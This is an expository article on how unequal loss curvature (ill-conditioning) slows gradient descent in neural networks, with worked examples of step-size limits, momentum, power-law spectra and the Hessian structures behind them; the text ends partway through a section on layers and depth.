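# Unequal loss curvature and why it slows gradient descent on neural networks

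## Loss, curvature and step size

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. The longest safe step depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move. In a typical network the loss curves sharply along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, yet plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them. That step must be short enough to avoid overshooting in the sharply curved directions, so progress along the flat ones is slow. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Many training techniques, from the choice of step size to optimizers that rescale the gradient, are attempts to cope with it.

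### Descending the loss

Write w for the list of all the parameters. For each training example the network turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function compares that prediction with the correct answer, the label. The result is a number Lᵢ(w), small when the prediction is good. Training tries to make the average over all n examples small:

L(w) = (1/n) · (L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + Lₙ(w))

Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, call this average the empirical risk, to distinguish it from the expected loss on examples not yet collected. Plotted as a height above the space of parameters, L forms a surface. This surface is a bowl for linear regression but far less regular for deep networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe many local minima, flat plateaus and saddle points,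 where the slope is zero but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

new w = w − η ∇L(w)

η is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient on all n training examples at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a minibatch, a small random set of B examples, and draws a new one for each step. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

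Sampling saves computation because examples repeat information. Bottou and colleagues imagine a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient takes ten times as much computation as on the smaller set but points in the same direction, while a stochastic step takes no more computation than before. Real data are only approximately redundant, but the advantage is large in practice. When Bottou and colleagues trained a classifier on RCV1, a collection of news stories, SGD lowered the loss much faster per example read than L-BFGS, a strong full-batch method. SGD slowed drastically after an epoch or two, and they had to try several step sizes before they found one that worked so well.

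### A bowl with two parameters

Two parameters are enough to show what goes wrong. Take the loss

L = (100x² + y²)/2

which has its minimum at x = y = 0. Its level curves, the lines of equal loss, are ellipses. The curve L = 50 crosses the x axis at distance 1 from the centre and the y axis at distance 10, so the bowl is a long, narrow valley that runs along y.

The gradient is (100x, y), so the slope along x changes by 100 for each unit moved in x, and the slope along y changes by 1 for each unit moved in y. These rates of change are the curvatures along the two axes. The Hessian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j, so here its rows are (100, 0) and (0, 1). An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch, which equals the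 curvature along that direction. The x axis is the bowl's steep direction, with eigenvalue 100, and the y axis is its flat direction, with eigenvalue 1. Along the diagonal between them, the curvature is the average, 50.5.

A steep direction can involve changing several parameters at once. Rotating the bowl by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with 50.5 in both diagonal entries and either 49.5 or −49.5 in both off-diagonal entries, depending on the direction of rotation. The eigenvalues are still 100 and 1, but each eigenvector now mixes the two parameters in equal amounts. In a real network, an eigenvector may mix millions of parameters.

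At the point (1, 1) the gradient is (100, 1), so descent moves almost entirely along x, although the direction to the minimum is diagonal. One step multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. With η = 0.01, x reaches zero in one step, while y only falls to 0.99. With η = 0.02, x alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and with any larger η each jump is longer than the last. In general, the limit on the step size for a bowl is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur et al., 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues 20 and 1, where the limit is 0.1. A step size of 0.09 converges in both directions, but 0.11 diverges along the steep direction even though it still converges along the flat one.

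The eigenvalues give two summary numbers. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, 100 in this bowl, and it limits the step size. The condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest positive curvature, also 100 here, and it measures how unequal the directions are. Cohen and colleagues warn that "sharpness" has had other meanings, many of them related to how well a network performs on new data. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the optimizer has rescaled it.

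### Why the bowl describes a network only locally

A network's loss is not a bowl, but near any point one can fit a quadratic function to it. For a small change d in the parameters, the second-order Taylor approximation is

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ d·H(w)d

The first term is the current loss, the second accounts for the slope, and the third accounts for the curvature. The formula is exact at any distance for the two-parameter bowl because the Hessian is the same everywhere. In a network, the Hessian changes with the parameters, and the formula leaves out that change.

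Even the smallest deep network has this property. It has two weights, a and b, in sequence, so an input of 1 produces the output ab. If the target is 1, the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. At the minimum a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. At a = 2, b = ½, which fits the target equally well, they are 4.25 and 0. Raising both weights by 0.1 from (1, 1) gives a true loss of 0.02205, close to the 0.02 given by the quadratic approximation at (1, 1). Raising both by 1 instead gives a true loss of 4.5, and lowering both by 1 gives 0.5, while the approximation gives 2 in both cases.

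*Self-Stabilization* (2022) reports that in test cases such as ResNet18, an image classifier, the quadratic approximation often overestimates or underestimates the loss along the steepest direction. One remedy is a third-order expansion, which includes how the curvature changes as the parameters move. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) use this expansion in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

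Negative curvature causes a more drastic failure. At a = b = 0 the little network sits on a saddle point, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The quadratic fitted there is ½ − ab, which falls without bound as a and b grow together, whereas the true loss never goes below zero. On this quadratic, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle along the eigenvalue −1 direction by 1 + η. With η = 0.01, that distance grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand steps, and a smaller step size only slows this growth.

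In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found this in language models with up to 787 million parameters. They froze the quadratic approximation of the loss at checkpoints from training and ran the optimizer on it. Because some negative curvature persisted throughout training, the optimizer diverged on the frozen quadratic at every step size, while the real training stayed stable. The eigenvalues at a checkpoint are therefore a good guide to the next few steps but a poor one to the next thousand.

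### Noise in the data and noise in the gradient

"Noise" can mean two things here. Data noise is variation in the inputs or labels that does not help predict the label. It is part of the examples, so it affects the shape of the loss surface. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random minibatch and the gradient on all the data. It makes the path of gradient descent more erratic without changing the loss surface.

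The bowl can serve for both. Suppose that every input consists of two numbers: s, which is +1 or −1 and equals the label, and u, which is random, unrelated to the label, and has mean zero and mean square 100. A linear model predicts pu + qs, with weights p and q. Over very many examples, half the average squared error comes to

L = (100p² + (q − 1)²)/2

This is the same bowl, with x = p and y = q − 1. Its steep direction comes entirely from the useless number u, while its flat direction comes from the one number worth learning. Full-batch training does not help, because the average loss itself has the curvature of 100. Similarly, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) proved in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* that the average Hessian of a simplified model of an image classifier is the sum of a term from the predictive feature and a term from the noise in the inputs.

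Gradient noise shrinks as the batch size B grows. Zhou and colleagues use the usual description, in which each stochastic step follows the true gradient plus a random error with mean zero and covariance Σ/B, where Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples differ. The factor 1/B arises because the errors of independent examples partly cancel when averaged, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical error, and full-batch descent has no such error.

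Either kind of noise can be present without the other's usual effect. At the minimum of the linear model, p = 0 and q = 1, the prediction is right for every example. Every minibatch then gives a gradient of exactly zero, so gradient noise has vanished, but the data noise still contributes its curvature of 100. Next, add a random error of variance τ² to each label. The average loss rises by τ²/2 everywhere and the curvature does not change at all. At the minimum, however, the examples now disagree about which way to go, and the minibatch gradient has variance 100τ²/B along x and τ²/B along y. (In a nonlinear network with a finite training set, prediction errors also enter the Hessian, so label noise can bend the surface too.)

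The hundredfold difference between those two variances fits a more general pattern. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves for its own model that the variance of the gradient noise along a direction is proportional, up to constants, to the curvature along it. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) splits gradient noise in training on fresh examples into a part due to the model's remaining error, which fades as the fit improves, and a part due to label noise, which persists.

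### Flatter is not the same as better conditioned

Sharpness limits the step size, but low sharpness does not necessarily make a problem easy, as three examples of bowl-shaped losses show.

| Eigenvalues | Sharpness | Largest stable step size | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 10 and 0.001 | 10 | 0.2 | 10,000 |

Dividing the loss by ten turns a bowl with eigenvalues 100 and 1 into one with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1. The new bowl is flatter and allows a step size ten times as large, but its gradients are ten times smaller, so gradient descent follows the same path in the same number of steps. A bowl with eigenvalues 10 and 0.001 has the same maximum curvature as the new bowl but is much worse conditioned. At half the largest stable step size, each step removes 0.01% of the remaining distance along this bowl's flattest direction,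 compared with 1% in the original.

In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found a similar contrast in a real network. They trained two versions of a ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, that differed only in batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and standard deviation. One version computed these statistics on each minibatch, as is standard, and the other on the full dataset. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was about the same in both throughout training, but the full-dataset version learned much more slowly, and its largest eigenvalues were much further from the rest. Sharpness alone therefore does not measure how difficult a network is to train. The wider spread of eigenvalues may not have caused the whole delay, because the change in normalization also altered the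 gradients.

Sharpness gets more attention partly because it is easier to measure, though measuring it is still hard for large models. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the methods that find its largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix can need hundreds of iterations. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute, critical sharpness, that takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. It equals 2 divided by the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss. They applied it to models of up to 7 billion parameters.

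The stand-in measures curvature along the update, which may not be the direction of greatest curvature. For gradient descent on a quadratic, it equals an average of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared gradient component along its eigenvector. In the original bowl it is 99.99 at the point (1, 1) but only 1.98 at (0.001, 1), on the valley floor. From the second point, one update with step size 1 lowers the loss from 0.50005 to 0.49005, but another with the same step size raises it to about 4,800.

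The condition number is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues, and a network may have many close to zero. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, point out that an eigenvalue about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the largest is indistinguishable from rounding error. They take the absolute value of negative eigenvalues and replace the smallest eigenvalue with a fixed cutoff when it is too small. A very large condition number for a real network can therefore reflect the choice of cutoff as much as the shape of the loss.

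## How one step size leaves flat directions slow

On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent moves along each Hessian eigenvector independently, so each step amounts to one multiplication per direction. From this we can derive the limit on the step size, the speed of the flat directions and the effect of momentum. With thousands of directions instead of two, the same multiplication can also produce a loss curve that keeps falling throughout training, but ever more slowly.

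### One factor per direction

Suppose all the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are positive, and write eᵢ for the error along eigenvector i, meaning the distance along it from the minimum to the current parameters. The loss is

L = L* + ½(λ₁e₁² + λ₂e₂² + …)

where L* is the lowest loss possible. The slope along eigenvector i is λᵢeᵢ, which involves no other direction. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times this slope, so

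new eᵢ = (1 − ηλᵢ) eᵢ

After t steps, the error along direction i is (1 − ηλᵢ)^t times its initial value. The direction's contribution to the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t). The product ηλᵢ therefore determines how quickly both shrink.

| ηλᵢ | Effect of each step on the error |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Shrinks and keeps its sign |
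| Exactly 1 | Reaches zero at once |
| Between 1 and 2 | Overshoots the minimum: changes sign and shrinks |
| Exactly 2 | Changes sign and keeps its size |
| Above 2 | Changes sign and grows |

On the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, gradient descent starts at (1, 1) with η = 0.015. Over three steps, the steep error goes from 1 to −0.5, 0.25 and then −0.125, while the flat error falls only from 1 to 0.956.

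The run converges only if ηλᵢ is below 2 in every direction, hence the stability limit of η < 2/λ_max. (Many networks nevertheless train right at this limit, for reasons that need more than a fixed bowl to explain.)

The stability limit on the step size η also caps how fast the error shrinks along flat directions. If the direction with curvature 1 were the only one, any η below 2 would be stable, and η = 1 would remove all of its error in one step. When another direction has curvature 100, η must stay below 0.02, so each step removes less than 2% of the error along the flat direction. For a direction a thousand times flatter than the steepest, each step removes less than 0.2%.

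### The best fixed step size

With η = 0.01, a hundredfold reduction of the flat error in the bowl takes 459 steps. A larger η speeds up the flat direction, but past 0.01 it makes the steep one overshoot. The best compromise is the step size at which the two shrink equally fast, where ηλ_max − 1 = 1 − ηλ_min. This gives

η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min)

and each step then multiplies the size of both errors by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number λ_max/λ_min. Every curvature in between shrinks at least as fast.

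In the bowl, the best step size is 2/101, or about 0.0198, and each step multiplies the size of the error by 99/101. Reducing the error a hundredfold now takes 231 steps. Tuning a fixed step size can therefore only roughly halve the number of steps, and doing so means running 1% below the stability limit, where the steep error flips sign at every step. For large κ, the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, so the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps at κ = 10,000.

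Varying the step size can speed up gradient descent, but a small error in the assumed curvature can undo the gain. In the bowl, a step of 0.01 removes the steep error exactly and a step of 1 then removes the flat one, so two steps reach the minimum. But if the steep curvature is really 101 rather than 100, the first step leaves x at −0.01, and the second multiplies this by −100 and returns x to its starting value of 1. *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions* (Velikanov and Yarotsky, 2022) studies more careful schedules of long and short steps. These speed up gradient descent on a quadratic, but the gain is very sensitive to any deviation of the loss from a quadratic.

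### Momentum

A sturdier remedy is momentum, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains its other name, the heavy ball method: the parameters behave like a ball rolling down a valley, too heavy to bounce back and forth strongly between the walls. Each update adds a fraction β of the previous move:

new w = w − η∇L(w) + β(w − previous w)

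Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, work out what this does along a single direction of curvature λ. The next error depends on the last two:

next e = (1 + β − ηλ) e − β · previous e

Solutions of such a recursion are combinations of powers r^k, where k counts the steps and r solves r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0. The product of the two roots is β. If the roots are complex, they have equal size, so each has size √β. The error then oscillates inside an envelope that shrinks by a factor of √β per step. Curvature affects the frequency of the oscillation but not how fast the envelope shrinks.

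The roots are complex when ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)². The trick is to choose η and β so that all the curvatures just fit into this window, with ηλ_min at its lower end and ηλ_max at its upper end. Dividing one condition by the other and taking square roots gives

√κ = (1 + √β)/(1 − √β), or √β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

This is the rate of the best fixed step with √κ in place of κ. In the bowl, √κ is 10, so √β is 9/11, and the envelope shrinks a hundredfold in about 23 steps instead of 231. The corresponding step size is 4/121, about 0.033. Plain gradient descent would diverge at this step size, but momentum raises the stability limit to 2(1 + β)/λ_max.

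The figure of 23 leaves out the start of the run. The two curvatures are at the ends of the window, where the two roots coincide and the error has an extra factor that grows linearly with the number of steps. Starting from rest at (1, 1), the flat error takes 33 steps to fall a hundredfold. The steep error first grows to 3.7 times its initial size and takes 45 steps in total.

The square root also rests on strong assumptions: the curvature stays constant, the gradient is exact, and whoever sets η and β knows the largest and smallest curvatures. In practice people usually fix β in advance. With the common value of 0.9, the window spans curvatures that differ by a factor of about 1,440. A network can easily have directions too flat to fall within the window, and for those the roots are real. Wang and colleagues show that, when β is close to 1, such a direction soon behaves as it would under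 plain gradient descent with step size η/(1 − β). With β = 0.9 it moves about ten times as fast as it would without momentum at the same η, but its speed is again proportional to its curvature.

Nesterov momentum, a popular variant, computes the gradient at the point where momentum alone would carry the parameters. On a quadratic, this replaces β with β(1 − ηλ). Oscillations in steep directions die out sooner when ηλ is moderate, but progress in very flat directions is almost unchanged.

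### Many directions at once

With only two curvatures, the loss soon falls exponentially, so each further hundredfold reduction of the error in the flat direction takes the same number of steps. Networks have many curvatures, commonly modeled as a power law in which the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−a). *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that such spectra are widespread and that random network layers nearly preserve them, though their decay flattens slowly with depth.

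Let the i-th direction also hold a share of the initial excess loss (the loss above L*) proportional to i^(−b), with b above 1 so that the shares have a finite sum. With η = 1/λ₁, the product ηλᵢ is i^(−a), and after t steps direction i retains a fraction

(1 − i^(−a))^(2t) ≈ exp(−2t · i^(−a))

of its loss. This is close to 0 if i is well below (2t)^(1/a) and close to 1 if i is well above it. At any moment, then, gradient descent has finished the directions up to about that rank and has barely touched the rest. The loss that remains is roughly the sum of the shares beyond that rank. The sum of i^(−b) over all i above some rank m is proportional to m^(−(b−1)), so

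remaining loss ∝ t^(−(b−1)/a)

Each direction decays exponentially, but the sum over all of them is a power law, because ever slower directions take over.

For a = b = 2, the loss falls as 1/√t. Summing the exact factors shows that the excess loss reaches 1% of its initial value after about 1,450 steps, when about 54 directions are finished. Another hundredfold drop requires finishing a hundred times as many directions. The last of these are ten thousand times flatter, so reaching that point takes ten thousand times as many steps, about 14.5 million in all.

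Bach (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization*, derives the exact constant as well as the exponent, and explains why the result is consistent with the textbook guarantee that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t. The bound in that guarantee is proportional to the squared distance between the starting point and the minimum. For a = b = 2, every direction contributes the same amount to that squared distance, so it grows without limit as directions are added and the bound stops being useful. When the distance stays finite, (b − 1)/a is above 1, so the power law falls faster than 1/t.

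The loss can fall with an exponent well below 1. In 2022 Velikanov and Yarotsky trained a classifier on MNIST, a small standard dataset of handwritten digits, in a regime where a network behaves like a linear model and its curvatures stay fixed. The curvatures fell with an exponent a of about 1.37, and the loss in directions beyond rank i fell with an exponent b − 1 of about 0.34. The ratio (b − 1)/a gives a predicted loss proportional to t^(−0.25), and the measured loss followed this until very late in training. At that rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as many steps.

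Momentum's effect on such a curve depends on whether β stays fixed. Velikanov and Yarotsky prove that a constant β does not change the exponent and only divides the number of steps needed by 1/(1 − β) in the long run, as it does for a single flat direction. If β instead approaches 1 on a suitable schedule, the exponent doubles. For Nesterov momentum with such a schedule, Bach finds that an exponent ω becomes the smaller of 2ω and ω + 1. With a = b = 2, the loss then falls as 1/t, and a hundredfold drop takes a hundred times as many steps instead of ten thousand times as many. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) extends the idea to minibatch training. In a simple random-feature model, momentum settings that depend on model size improve the exponent over SGD.

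Conjugate gradients recomputes the step size and momentum at every step to lower the loss as far as possible. On a quadratic, no method that builds its steps from past gradients does better. Its loss still follows a power law on these problems, with an exponent of at most (2 + a)(b − 1)/a in the worst case, so it remains slow when the exponent is small. In practice, rounding errors build up quickly and remove much of its advantage.

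### When the condition number misleads

With a = 2 and a million directions, the condition number is 10¹². A bound based only on this number guarantees a hundredfold drop in the loss after 2.3 trillion steps. Gradient descent actually takes 1,450 steps, the same as before, because a flat direction slows training only if it still contributes to the loss, and the flattest directions contribute almost nothing.

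Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, turn this into an exact criterion. Let T be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. By time T, gradient descent has dealt with curvatures well above 1/T and has hardly affected those well below. They prove, for a linear model and under suitable regularity conditions, that the learnable part of the loss falls as T^(−q) if and only if the initial loss in directions with curvature below x is proportional to x^q for small x. (Minibatch noise adds a further term, which can have an exponent of its own.)

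Power-law curvature is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a power-law loss curve. In one of their examples, the curvatures follow an exact power law, but the squared target weights fall as e^(−i), which leaves exponentially little loss in the flat directions. Without gradient noise, the loss falls faster than any power of T. In another example, both the curvatures and the shares of the loss fall exponentially with rank, but the loss curve is still a power law.

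It is harder to establish how much loss real networks have in their flat directions. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues examined a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalization and found that eigenvalues very close to zero contributed almost half of the sum of all the eigenvalues' absolute values. They concluded that these directions matter too much to ignore in training. But that conclusion follows only if the errors are of similar size in steep and flat directions, which the eigenvalues alone cannot show.

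AliAhmad and Shukla offer newer evidence that training can succeed without many directions. They worked with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation and are notoriously ill-conditioned. At each step they kept only the Hessian eigenvectors that carried nearly all of the gradient, then searched for a good step size along the resulting direction. On four standard equations, including the heat and wave equations, this matched training in the full space. The subset changed during training and often remained ill-conditioned, so the experiment does not show that flat directions are dispensable in general. Selecting directions by their share of the gradient also tends to exclude flat ones. At (1, 1) in the bowl, the flat direction accounts for about 1% of the loss but only 0.01% of the squared gradient.

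### From word frequencies to training curves

For one simple language model, the curvatures can be read directly from the data. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyse a linear model trained with squared error to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the one before it. Its Hessian eigenvalues are the token frequencies, so common tokens correspond to steep directions and rare tokens to flat ones.

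They assume that the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), and that the tokens following any given token, sorted by frequency, obey the same law. The curvatures and the shares of the loss then have the same exponent, a = b = α. For α above 1, the loss falls as t^(−(1 − 1/α)), which matches the general formula, and vocabulary size hardly matters.

Real text is close to α = 1, the pattern known as Zipf's law, where the formula no longer holds. The shares 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have no finite sum, and every tenfold range of ranks holds about the same amount of loss, however rare the words. The loss therefore falls only logarithmically with the number of steps. In a large vocabulary of d tokens, reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes a number of steps proportional to d^(1−ε). A rough model needs few steps, but as ε gets smaller, the number of steps comes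 close to growing in proportion to the vocabulary.

For a vocabulary of 31,622 tokens, the largest that Kunstner and Bach tested, their formula for the loss gives the following approximate figures:

| Excess loss removed | Steps of gradient descent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37 |
| 90% | 3,700 |
| 99% | 22,800 |

The condition number of this problem equals the size of the vocabulary. The standard bound based on it, (1 − 1/κ)^t, guarantees the first 50% of the reduction in loss only after about 21,900 steps, roughly 600 times more than needed. The bound is much less misleading near the end of the run, when the remaining loss comes from the rarest words. Kunstner and Bach also computed the loss with word frequencies from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and the number of steps grew with the vocabulary much as predicted. These results apply to full-batch training of a linear model, in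 which the Hessian never changes.

Wang, Liu and Chen tested whether a similar description fits real language models. They used plain SGD to train small GPT-style networks with 124 million and 300 million parameters under various schedules for the step size and batch size. Schedules with the same ratio of batch size to step size gave nearly identical loss curves when plotted against T, now the running sum of the step sizes. A formula fitted to one schedule also predicted the loss under another without refitting. In these fits, the part of the loss due to unlearned signal fell with an exponent below 1, as in the MNIST example. They obtained this exponent from the loss curves rather than from measured curvatures, so the result supports the mechanism only indirectly.

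Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, connect the same mathematics to the "Chinchilla" formula, which developers use to plan large training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to data (this α is unrelated to word frequencies). They represent a finite network as a quadratic problem with only the d steepest directions available. The loss in the missing directions depends on the size of the network and corresponds to the second term. The remaining loss in the available directions falls as a power of the number of steps and corresponds to the third term. This power law lasts for about 1/(ηλ_min) steps, where λ_min is the smallest available curvature. After that, the remaining loss is in the flattest directions and falls exponentially.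 With a million directions and a = 2, the exponential fall would begin after 10¹² steps.

The formula derived from the quadratic matches the measured one only in form. To connect them, Volkova and colleagues treat steps as tokens and assume an unspecified conversion between the theoretical loss and the real one. It is also hard to infer the curvatures from a fitted exponent. When they fitted the formula to language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained with the AdamW optimizer, the constant A came out as 4,966 with an error of 4,612, and very different pairs of constant and exponent described the same runs almost equally well.

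## What makes curvature unequal in neural networks

Fitted loss curves provide little information about a network's curvatures. Two more direct approaches are to derive the curvatures from their causes, such as the scale of the inputs, the classes in the data and the depth of the network, and to measure the spectrum, the full set of Hessian eigenvalues. The spectrum can be measured even when the Hessian is far too large to write down.

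### The Gauss–Newton part and the residual part

A change in the parameters changes the network's outputs, and the outputs change the loss. For training example i, let zᵢₖ be output k, and let Jᵢ be the matrix of output sensitivities, whose rows are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Let rᵢₖ be the slope of the loss with respect to output k, and Aᵢ the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the outputs. Differentiating twice and averaging over the examples gives

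H = average of JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + average of Σₖ rᵢₖ∇²zᵢₖ

The first term, the Gauss–Newton part, consists of the output sensitivities weighted by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second term, the residual part, is the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters, weighted by the prediction errors.

For half the squared error, Aᵢ is the identity matrix and rᵢₖ is the prediction minus the target. Classifiers and language models usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The outputs are then scores called logits, one per class, which the network converts into probabilities pₖ. Aᵢ then has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on its diagonal and −pₖpₗ elsewhere. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an example adds less to the Gauss–Newton part as the probability of one class approaches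 1.

In the network with two weights and output ab, the output sensitivities are (b, a), so the Gauss–Newton part has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The residual part has zeros on its diagonal and the error, ab − 1, in the other two entries. At the minimum a = b = 1, the error is zero, so the eigenvalues, 2 and 0, come from the Gauss–Newton part alone. At the saddle point a = b = 0, both sensitivities are zero, so the eigenvalues, 1 and −1, come from the residual part alone.

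With both loss functions, the Gauss–Newton part has no negative eigenvalues, so all negative curvature comes from the residual part. The residual part is zero when every prediction is exact or when the outputs depend linearly on the parameters. It matters most early in training and on data that the network cannot fit.

Leaving out negative curvature can make a quadratic approximation last longer. The frozen quadratics of Cai and colleagues diverged because of it. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, ran a similar test on a language model with 150 million parameters but kept only the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature. With 64 text sequences per batch, the quadratic fitted halfway through training failed almost at once. The one fitted after 90% of training predicted the fall in the loss to within 10% for about 3,800 steps, even though its curvatures stayed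 fixed.

### Inputs that are not centred

In linear regression, the output sensitivities are the inputs, and the residual part is zero. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the Hessian is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of inputs i and j. The Hessian does not depend on the labels, which is why the useless input u could make the first bowl steep. Correlation between inputs also makes the eigenvalues unequal. Two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.98 give eigenvalues of 1.98 and 0.02.

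A nonzero mean can make curvature unequal even when the inputs are independent and have equal variance. With 100 independent inputs, each with mean 1 and variance 1, the average square of an input is 2 and the average product of two different inputs is 1, so the Hessian is the identity matrix plus a matrix of ones. Its eigenvalue is 101 along the direction that changes all the weights equally and 1 in the 99 perpendicular directions. Raising all the weights equally shifts the predictions for nearly every example the same way, whereas a change whose entries sum to zero affects predictions only through the inputs' deviations from their means.

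With the best fixed step size, gradient descent takes 233 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold. If we first subtract the mean from each input, every eigenvalue is 1 and gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. Adding an intercept to the uncentred problem raises the condition number from 101 to about 10,400, because raising each weight slightly and lowering the intercept about a hundred times as much leaves the predictions almost unchanged. The extreme eigenvalues become about 102 and 0.0098. Centring the inputs fixes this problem too.

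The analysis goes back to *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1991), which treated the Hessian of a simple network as a sum of outer products of random vectors (the outer product of a vector with itself is the matrix of all products of its entries), calculated its spectrum and derived the learning time from it. This gave a theoretical reason to prefer centred variables to biased ones. The same reasoning applies inside a deep network, where each layer's inputs are the outputs of the layer before. For example, units that never produce a negative output have a positive mean, so they give the next layer biased inputs.

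Centring the inputs does not make the eigenvalues exactly equal on a finite training set. With 400 examples of the 100 inputs, random-matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between roughly 0.25 and 2.25 after centring, although the true variances are all 1.

### Classes and clustered gradients

Deep classifiers show a similar pattern, with a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers separate from it. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found this pattern and reported that the outliers depended on the data and the bulk on the architecture. In small networks, the number of outliers was roughly one less than the number of classes. Vardan Papyan and others later found that trained vision networks also had about as many outliers as classes.

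*Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019) explains the outliers through the gradients of the logits. Across several architectures and datasets, Fort and Ganguli found that the gradients of one class's logit point in similar directions for different examples, while those of different logits are nearly perpendicular. Each gradient therefore has a part shared across examples and a part specific to its example. Averaging over the data preserves the shared part and shrinks the rest.

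Suppose that 1,000 examples each have a gradient that is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a vector of its own, also of length 1, and that all these vectors are perpendicular. The average of the gradients' outer products then has one eigenvalue of 1.001 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.001. The mean gradient produces the large eigenvalue, just as the mean input did in the uncentred-input example. With many classes, there is one such direction for each logit. Cross-entropy removes one of these outliers, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

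Fort and Ganguli's model omits the residual part of the Hessian and treats the gradients and probabilities as independent random quantities. It still reproduces the outlier eigenvalues, which suggests that clustering of the gradients is enough to produce them, but it assumes the clustering rather than explaining it. It also predicts that the outliers disappear into the bulk when the parts of the gradients not shared within a cluster become too large.

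A second paper called *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) proposes a more general explanation based on symmetry. In the uncentred example, ninety-nine eigenvalues are equal because swapping any two inputs leaves the problem the same. Arjevani shows that changing the architecture, the data distribution or the measure of distance between parameters can reveal a similarly symmetric case near a trained network, where many eigenvalues are exactly equal or exactly zero. Returning to the original network breaks the symmetry and splits these eigenvalues into clusters and outliers. The detailed analysis covers three-layer networks, with applications to convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

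### Layers and depth

The loss curvature along one layer's weights depends on the weights of the other layers. In the two-weight network at a = 2 and b = ½, the curvature is 0.25 along a and 4 along b, because each weight scales the effect of changing the other.

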